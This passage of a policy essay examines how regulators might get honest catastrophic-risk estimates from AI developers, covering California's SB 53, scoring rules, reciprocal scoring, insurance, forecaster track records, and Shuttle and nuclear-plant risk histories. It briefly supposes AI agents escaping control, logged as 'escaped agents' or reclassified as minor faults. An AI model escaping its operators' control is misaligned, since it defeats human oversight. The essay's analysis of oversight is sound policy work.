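California has tried to deter false statements with fines. SB 53 forbids a developer to make "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The ban applies to developers of the most advanced models, not only the large ones with heavier duties under the law, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. While considering the bill, legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly.

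The exception requires both good faith and a reasonable belief. A chief executive who sincerely believed that the risk was zero, after ignoring every warning from the company's own researchers, would have trouble showing that the belief was reasonable. A company whose leaders privately estimated 15% and told the public 1% would not meet the good-faith requirement. But a disaster alone would not prove that the 1% was false, so the state would need evidence of what those leaders thought, such as emails, an internal survey or a witness.

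The ban therefore works much better against a plain lie than against the kind of error that Behn and colleagues found in German banks. A developer might consider six defensible methods of estimating the risk and adopt the one with the lowest result. Each assumption may be reasonable, and the staff may believe the answer, but the number would still be biased. The developer could probably rely on the exception. A rule that made companies publish their method, including the alternatives they rejected, would work better against this conduct.

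Nobody routinely checks whether a developer's statements are true. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and the company denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Employees may be the best source of evidence, since they can compare a public estimate with what colleagues say at work. SB 53 protects those who report that a large developer has made false statements about its safety framework, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

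Even with good informants, the fine looks small. Plosser and Santos cite an economic argument that a company will report honestly only if the expected punishment for misreporting is greater than the cost of telling the truth. Let q be the chance that the state detects and proves a false statement, F the fine, and G what the company gains by making it. The fine deters the company if

q × F > G.

With the maximum fine of $1 million and a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty for misreporting is $100,000. Avoiding even a short delay to a major model would be worth far more. Reputational damage or a lawsuit under other laws would add to the penalty, and may matter more than the fine to a company about to sell shares.

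Critics of the clause fear that it will deter candour as well as lies. A developer can avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk by saying nothing, so its lawyers may tell executives to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. The clause would be most likely to deter people from stating views that differ from prevailing opinion, because officials might think those views unreasonable. Defenders reply that large developers must still report their risk assessments, including those of internal use, which go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Critics answer that these duties don't cover podcasts, where most of the public estimates have come from.

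Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different statements. Developers have to produce the compulsory reports, but can write them in cautious language without a single probability. Nearly all the numbers the public has come from informal remarks, which people could stop making. There is little sign so far that they have. Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026, when the law was in force, and other Anthropic staff issued their own warnings. They were speaking personally, though, and the ban applies to developers. A state is also unlikely to prosecute a company for exaggerating the danger of its own products. Executives who think the risk is low but can't prove it have the most reason to fall silent.

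If a regulator required every developer to answer the same question, developers could not stay silent, but they would still fear that an honest answer of 10% would later appear in a complaint like California's. Legislators could remove that fear by barring courts from treating the estimate as evidence that a harm was foreseeable, while leaving companies liable for what they did. American pilots received similar protection when they reported their mistakes to NASA. But the rule would deprive prosecutors of useful evidence and make it harder to hold a company responsible for a disaster it had predicted and risked anyway.

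## Can developers be rewarded for accuracy?

Protection from lawsuits would remove one penalty for candour. A regulator could also reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score if they state what they believe. Such rules work well for forecasts of rain and elections, but badly for a disaster that may never happen or that would leave nobody to score the forecast.

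### Two scoring rules

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule as a way to judge weather forecasts. If p is the stated probability, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain loses 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected loss is

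q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Any departure from the truth therefore worsens the expected score.

Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster loses −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster again minimizes expected loss by reporting honestly. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. A Brier loss never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero.

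### Why rare disasters defeat them

Suppose a firm believes that its models have a 1% chance of causing a defined catastrophe this year, but reports 0.1%. Its expected Brier loss rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², which is 0.000081. The honest firm already expects to lose 0.0099, so the lie makes its score less than 1% worse. Under the logarithmic score the lie costs

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014,

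compared with an honest expected loss of 0.056.

To make honesty pay, a regulator would have to turn these losses into money. If the lower figure saves the firm just $1 million, perhaps by avoiding a short delay, the regulator needs charges like these to cancel the gain:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each whole point of loss | $12.3 billion | $71 million |
| Honest firm's bill after a quiet year | $1.2 million | $0.7 million |
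| Understating firm's bill after a quiet year | $12,000 | $71,000 |
| Honest firm's bill after a catastrophe | $12.1 billion | $327 million |
| Understating firm's bill after a catastrophe | $12.3 billion | $491 million |

The logarithmic score looks far more practical, but a developer might gain much more than $1 million from a low estimate. If it gains $100 million, every charge grows a hundredfold, and the understating firm would owe $49 billion after a catastrophe. It would probably be bankrupt by then, so the additional debt would not deter it from understating the risk.

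The firm that understates the risk also pays less in every year without a catastrophe, which by its own estimate is 99 years in 100. At that rate, a chief executive who expects to stay for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before the lie costs anything.

A track record would not expose a firm that understated its risk either. Ten developers operating for five years make 50 firm-years. If the true risk is 1% per firm per year, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is 0.99^50, or 61%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 95%. Firm-years without a catastrophe always favour the lower figure, even when the higher one is right, but 50 of them favour it by only about 1.6 to 1. It would take about 330 to favour it by 20 to 1.

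Nobody could pay or collect the charge after human extinction. A regulator could instead pay first, giving a firm $100 million now in return for a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, a firm that put the chance of extinction in that time at 25% could promise to repay $133 million and expect to break even. A firm that put it at 1% could promise only $101 million. That extra $1 million is about 0.1% a year, which ordinary differences in interest rates would hide. The method might reveal that a firm thinks extinction is fairly likely, but it can't distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

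### Scoring smaller events

A regulator could instead score developers on events that happen often, such as security incidents, safeguard failures and the arrival of new abilities. Suppose a firm believes that each of five safeguards has a 10% chance of failing in a given week, but reports 5%. If the failures are independent, the regulator would need about 145 forecasts on average before the results favoured 10% over 5% by 20 to 1. At five forecasts a week, that would take about seven months.

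Forecasts of ordinary events can be accurate. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 fields, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). It also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which weakens the case for extending the method to catastrophes.

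One survey has already tried something close to this for AI risk. The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, collected forecasts from 421 people on how AI would develop during 2025. Several questions concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for this risk? | Median forecast | Outcome |
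|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Models acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts for the first three questions have an average Brier loss of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill. The fourth question shows a more serious weakness in the method, because the company whose ratings people were forecasting also decided whether there would be a rating.

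A developer with money at stake on its forecasts would have more opportunities of this kind. It could delay a release to make a predicted date come true, or classify an escape as a minor fault. Some of the survey's respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, because such scores might attract scrutiny. This may be one reason their median forecast for the best score was 62%, when the actual best was 82%. A regulator would need to define each event in advance and have someone other than the developer judge whether it had happened.

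### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

Even a perfect record of forecasting safeguard failures would help only if people who forecast small events well also forecast catastrophes well. The best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

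The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction and superforecasters gave 0.38%, and prizes for persuading others did little to close that gap.

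Neither group is an ideal reference point. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been unusually worried to begin with. The superforecasters were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the years to 2070.

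The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by then. Both the experts and the superforecasters had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier losses of 0.84 and 0.95. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

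Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts were also right to worry more about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual.

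The institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The most and least accurate forecasters were about equally worried about extinction. A regulator could use scores on small events to find developers who forecast such events badly, but on this evidence it should not use them to decide whose probability of catastrophe to believe.

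### Conditional estimates

Officials mostly want to know how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, so they might ask a developer to estimate the chance of disaster both if the government imposes the rule and if it doesn't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, warn against treating the difference between two such estimates as the effect of the rule. They use the example of mask requirements and Covid-19 deaths. Governments were more likely to require masks when many people were dying, so an honest forecaster who believed that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a requirement than without one.

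The same trap is easy to build for AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it is, the government will notice and order a pause with 80% probability. If it isn't, the government will order one anyway with 10% probability. Dangerous models carry a 10% risk of disaster without a pause and 5% with one, while safe models carry none. Then

P(disaster given a pause) = (0.40 / 0.45) × 5% ≈ 4.4%

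P(disaster given no pause) = (0.10 / 0.55) × 10% ≈ 1.8%.

The pause halves the risk from dangerous models, yet the two honest answers make it look more than twice as dangerous as doing nothing.

Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That is the right question for a regulator, but the answer can't be scored, because nobody can observe the outcomes both with and without the policy under the same conditions.

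Ordinary conditional forecasts are easier to score. The regulator applies the Brier score if the condition is met and cancels the forecast if it isn't. This rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't control the condition, and a developer often can. It might report a 0.1% risk with the safeguard it prefers and a 20% risk without it. If it then releases the model with the safeguard, the 20% forecast is cancelled and never scored.

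Independent AI forecasters would not have this conflict of interest, and they have improved. In June 2026, Abaluck found that the best models still trailed superforecasters. By November, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

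### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters without a known outcome. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the best way to match them is to try to be accurate too.

Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They told one randomly chosen group that prizes would depend on the Brier score, and another that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. A third group knew that a lottery would decide its prizes. The first two groups were almost equally accurate on the main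 measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better.

The paper also explains how the method can fail. Suppose three people win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do a quick search and say 100 million, do serious research and say 500 million, or do no work and say zero. If two of them say zero, the third gains nothing by giving a different number. The researchers propose including at least one person who everyone knows will do the work honestly. Friends in different groups could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers need to conceal who is in which group.

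Both safeguards would be less reliable with developers, because a regulator would have only a handful of them to ask, they know one another, and most may prefer low estimates. If five firms each expected the others to report 0.1%, all five would report 0.1%.

Private information is a deeper problem, because it is the main reason for asking developers. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams, so that others will probably find whatever one forecaster knows. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with a confidential test result, because people at rival companies can't find it by searching.

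Their own mathematical model shows what a developer with such a result would do. Let α be the weight a forecaster gives to being right and π the weight of the prize for matching others. The best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π).

Suppose a firm's secret tests lead it to believe the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and it expects everyone else to say 2%. If it gave equal weight to reporting its own belief and to winning a prize for matching the others, it would report 11%. If the regulator tried to encourage accuracy by making the prize nine times as important as reporting its belief, the firm would report 3.8%. A larger prize would therefore suppress what the firm learned from its tests, which is the information the regulator most needs.

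Reciprocal scoring therefore suits independent panels better than developers. The 2022 tournament used it for long-range questions, and participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were in their long-range forecasts. This is some evidence that they misjudged their colleagues, but weaker evidence that they misjudged AI. People with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, in which case the method rewards conventional views even though those views could be wrong.

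### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer that underprices a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to be accurate even without a reward from a regulator. Suppose a law required each developer to buy $1 billion of cover against a defined disaster, and an insurer offered it for $15 million a year. To profit, the insurer must expect to pay out less than $15 million a year, so its estimate of the risk must be below 1.5% a year. The estimate could be far lower, because the premium also covers the insurer's costs and compensation for taking on a risk with no history of claims.

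A catastrophe bond transfers the risk to investors. They might place $500 million in a secure account and receive ordinary interest plus an extra 3% a year. If the defined disaster happens, they lose the money, which goes towards the damage even if the developer is bankrupt. Investors who thought the yearly chance of disaster was much above 3% would expect to lose money, so the extra interest is a rough upper limit on their estimate. If the bond were traded, a drop in its price after a bad incident would also show that investors had become more worried.

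These prices reflect what outsiders believe. A regulator could learn what a developer believes from the insurance it chooses. Suppose a developer must pay the first $1 billion of damage itself unless it pays an extra $10 million a year for the insurer to cover that too. If it declines, it presumably puts the yearly risk below 1%. But a developer that would have only $300 million left after a disaster can't lose more than that, so it would decline even if it put the risk at 3%.

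An insurer would also want to see test results before setting a price, and might refuse to pay if the developer had hidden a known failure. That could deter concealment more than California's $1 million fine. But insurance works only for disasters small enough for insurers and courts to survive.

The price of insurance against extinction would be close to zero whether the chance was 1% or 25%, so it can't be used to estimate the risk. The seller would never have to pay a claim and could accept any premium, while the buyer would get nothing in return.

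### Developers' forecasts against the outcomes

Leaders of AI companies have made many forecasts about what AI will be able to do, and the dates for some have passed. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts their answers with those of company leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that 2030 would most resemble the panel's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to some of those leaders' claims, and a 28% chance that it would most resemble the "slow" one.

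The 23% needs careful reading because the organisers asked what the average panelist would say in 2030. They revised their report after readers found an error in how it handled this wording, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Another critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and could not answer "none of these".

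The panel's forecasts have since moved slightly closer to the companies'. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median expert's midpoint estimate for the year was 2050. The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

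So far, company leaders' forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate than most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd found that most things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

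Individual predictions look less accurate. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. That collection judged most of its predictions about 2025 too optimistic, but it gathered striking ones, which tend to come from people who expect a lot from AI.

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast shows that a prediction can be hard to score even when it has a deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. Its best estimate was that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to shared projects, though the share was closer to 90%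 if one counted all useful code, including programs that people ran once and threw away. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* gave a more favorable assessment in March 2026, concluding that Amodei's main error was oversimplifying.

Amodei had not given a probability either. Redwood Research interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months, which would make his Brier loss 0.42 if the forecast failed and 0.12 if it succeeded. Which score he gets depends on which code counts, and he had an interest in the broader definition. Redwood Research trusts Anthropic's precise written claims more than its chief executive's spoken ones. It would like Anthropic to make more forecasts for the next three to 12 months, with clear tests of success, but worries that criticism like its own will discourage people from making forecasts at all.

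Forecasts like these would be useful to the EU's AI Office, which already receives companies' estimates of when they will reach the next risk tier. If a company's dates were regularly six months too early, officials could add six months. They could not apply the same correction to its probability of catastrophe, because the incentives differ. A company gains by announcing that powerful AI will arrive soon, which pushes its dates earlier, but fear of lawsuits and regulation pushes its estimates of harm down. None of these reviews scores a developer's estimates of harm, so officials have no record to show how much to raise them.

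## How operators' own accident estimates have fared

AI developers have no track record of estimating harm, but some older industries do. NASA managers and engineers estimated the odds of losing a Space Shuttle, owners of nuclear plants estimated the odds of a meltdown, and a virologist estimated the odds that his own laboratory would start a pandemic. Shuttles and reactors have since had enough accidents to test the estimates. Their history also shows whether the estimates improved decisions, which even a wrong estimate can do.

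### When a report changes a decision

An estimate is relevant to a regulator's decision only if some possible answer would change that decision. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms and knows that 100 are dangerous, but not which ones. It asks each firm whether its risk is low or high. Dangerous firms answer "low" 80% of the time, and safe firms 95% of the time.

| | Answer "low" | Answer "high" |
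|---|---|---|
| Dangerous firms | 80 | 20 |
| Safe firms | 855 | 45 |
| Share of these firms that are dangerous | 8.6% | 31% |

Before asking, the regulator would have given any firm a 10% chance of being dangerous. A "low" answer reduces that only to 8.6%, because nearly every firm gives the same answer. A "high" answer raises it to 31%, so the regulator learns much more from a "high" answer than from a "low" one.

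A firm's answer matters only if it changes what the regulator does next. If inspections are worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 20%, the regulator should inspect the 65 firms that answered "high". It will find 20 dangerous firms and miss 80. The answers make no difference if inspections are worthwhile at 5%, because the regulator should then inspect every firm, or if they are worthwhile only above 50%, because it should then inspect none.

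### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have flown a shuttle every day for about three centuries and expected to lose only one.

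NASA already had evidence against the lower figure. The shuttle's two boosters burned solid fuel, and a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

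The same thing happened when NASA had to study the danger of launching a spacecraft that carried plutonium. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set this aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the new figures had "no quantitative justification at all".

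Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers estimated a risk about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did, so technical knowledge did not guarantee a cautious estimate. Estimates within NASA also depended on whom Feynman asked, as they probably would within an AI company.

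Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep its funding, or may have believed it because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Jones adds that NASA's launch procedure required quantitative data to cancel a flight. Engineers who feared that cold weather would stiffen the booster seals could not supply enough data, while the managers did not have to support their estimate of 1 in 100,000 in the same way.

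Jones traces NASA's dislike of risk estimates to the Apollo moon programme. An early analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, and NASA's administrator, who thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm", stopped the work. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, agree that the results put NASA off, but add that they were much too pessimistic because the analysts had used cautious failure rates for each part. Jones goes too far in treating this decision as the cause of the Challenger accident, since NASA had known about the faulty seals for years and kept flying. But a disclosure rule could have a similar effect on estimates, because an organisation that fears the public reaction to them may stop making them, including the ones it needs for its own work.

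By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right.

The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, though. NASA later used its most recent risk model to estimate the risk at each stage of the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had shown engineers what to fix. A newspaper account quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Those figures may be somewhat high, since they would have given NASA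 only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss.

A careful analysis at the time would have helped, but its estimate would still have been too low. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) took the later model and removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents. They concluded that a detailed study just before Challenger's last flight would have understated the risk by a factor of about five. Most of the missing risk came from the two dangers that later destroyed shuttles, the booster seals and debris falling from the fuel tank.

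NASA became more candid after Challenger, but its estimates kept changing. When flights resumed in 1988, officials put the chance of disaster at 1 in 50, according to The New York Times (2005). The figure fell in stages to 1 in 254 in 1998, then rose to 1 in 123 early in the next decade. The danger was increasing in 1998, the year of the most reassuring of these estimates. NASA had stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, and more foam began to break off and hit the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that this raised the total risk by about 80%, starting with a flight in December 1998. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to earth because a piece of foam had punctured its wing.

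A narrower study, which NASA commissioned in the early 1990s, was more useful than any of these overall figures. It examined the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside and attributed about a tenth of the total risk to them. It also found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that share, so inspectors knew where to look first. Two years before the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted that the shuttle had lost two tiles in flight and that debris, probably from the tank's insulation, had knocked off one of them. The foam that destroyed Columbia hit the front edge of the wing, not the tiles, but the study had identified falling insulation as a danger and shown that responsibility for it was split between two NASA centres, one in charge of the tank and the other in charge of the tiles.

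Near misses could have helped in the same way. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a calculation that used the shuttle's minor failures before Challenger and put the risk much higher than NASA's estimates did. An AI developer's log of failed safeguards and escaped agents could support a similar calculation.

### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by following each possible accident step by step. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of a small broken pipe. The analyst asks whether the reactor shuts down, then whether the high-pressure pumps can replace the lost water, then whether each backup works. With invented numbers, if such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the pumps fail one time in 50 and the backup fails one time in 100, the yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is

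1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1 in 5 million.

The analyst repeats this for every route and adds up the results to get the core damage frequency, the chance per year that a reactor's fuel is seriously damaged.

The first full study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The American government, not an operator, commissioned it, but the agency that began it also promoted nuclear power. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

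Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Lochbaum quotes Robert Bernero of the NRC, who said in 1983 that risk analysis "had anticipated a TMI-type event", but that the industry had concentrated on comparing the totals with safety goals. Benjamin and colleagues are more critical of the study, saying that the accident became a core melt mainly because operators lacked instruments to diagnose the fault, a problem the study had not considered. Both accounts can be right, since an analyst may foresee a type of accident without foreseeing why people will fail to stop it.

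Benjamin and colleagues compare the study's estimate with what has happened since. They count three core-melt accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. The first two happened within 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the estimate. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times what the study estimated.

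This comparison is rough, partly because the study covered American reactors and only one of the three accidents was American. It also counts Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Counting each reactor gives five in 15,000, or 1 in 3,000. On the other hand, the three accidents could be partly bad luck. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The estimate was probably too low, but it was far closer to the truth than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers gave.

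The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988) told the owners of every American nuclear plant to find out which severe accidents were most likely there and how likely they were. Owners were to use their own engineers as much as possible, so that the knowledge stayed in the plant, and to have other staff check the work. They had to report their results and any planned improvements. The NRC could require changes if a plant broke its rules, and could recommend others if the benefit justified the cost. It postponed the study of earthquakes, fires and floods from outside, a category that includes the Fukushima tsunami.

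The NRC received 75 reports covering 108 reactors. Camp, Dingman and colleagues found in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* that the estimates for most boiling-water reactors, one of the two main types, fell within a tenfold range. Some of the variation reflected real differences in risk. Boiling-water reactors reported lower risks on average than pressurised-water reactors, the other main type, partly because they have more ways to pump water into the core. But plants also differed in their modelling assumptions and in how often they expected workers to make mistakes.

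Lochbaum looked for plants whose designs were nearly the same, which makes those choices easier to see:

- The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas share a standard design, but Callaway's owner reported that some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core.
- Indian Point 2 and 3 stood side by side in New York under different owners, and on paper one was over 25% more likely to have an accident.
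- Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee had the same owner. Watts Bar first appeared about 13 times more dangerous, and after some recalculation only twice as dangerous.

Lochbaum blames the NRC for demanding the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. He was writing for a campaigning group, but his comparisons use the owners' figures. He could make them because the NRC had put the reports in its public document room. The differences show that a regulator could not have ranked these plants by their reported totals, though, as with the banks' estimates of loan defaults, they don't prove that anyone was dishonest.

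He also lists assumptions that made all the totals too low. One was that plants obeyed every safety rule, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. Others were that designs had no errors, that ageing did no damage and that the steel vessel around the reactor could not fail.

The examinations were much better at finding things to repair. NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, a draft review published in 1996, counted more than 500 improvements that owners had made, planned or were considering. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, the doors between the turbine basement and rooms of safety equipment opened in a direction that left them too weak to hold back a flood. Finding this flaw didn't require an accurate core damage frequency, and the owner decided to change the way the doors swung. At Millstone 3 in Connecticut, an earthquake could have broken the bolts that anchored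 part of the emergency generators, so the owner replaced them.

The regulator believed that some of these changes might never have happened without the programme, though it had a reason to think well of its own programme. Many of the 500 were still only proposals. Owners of boiling-water reactors had carried out about 45% of the improvements to procedures by the time they reported.

Owners were more reluctant to say that their plants had "vulnerabilities". The NRC had not defined the word, and only about a fifth of owners reported any. Some counted a group of accidents as a vulnerability only if its yearly chance was above 1 in 10,000 or it made up more than half the plant's total risk. Others used only the first test. Turkey Point's owner in Florida counted only problems about which it had the highest confidence. The owners of about a third of plants had no clear definition. An AI regulator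 that asked whether a model was "dangerous" would probably get answers that were equally hard to compare. It could learn a good deal by asking each developer to list its five most likely routes to disaster and what it was doing about them.

The purpose of the numbers also changed. In the 1988 letter, the NRC had told owners that a full risk analysis could help them argue for changes to their operating rules and for dropping work of low safety value. Lochbaum complained that by 2000 the NRC was letting plants cut back tests and inspections based on these calculations. That gave owners the same reason as banks to prefer optimistic assumptions.

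American reactors have run for roughly 3,000 reactor-years since the examinations without a core melt, which is too little experience to show whether the plants' totals were right. The chance of such a record is 86% if the true risk is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and 55% if it is 1 in 5,000, so it only slightly favours the lower risk.

### A virologist's estimate of his own laboratory

Nuclear analysts at least agreed on a method for estimating accident risk. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that a lab worker might catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

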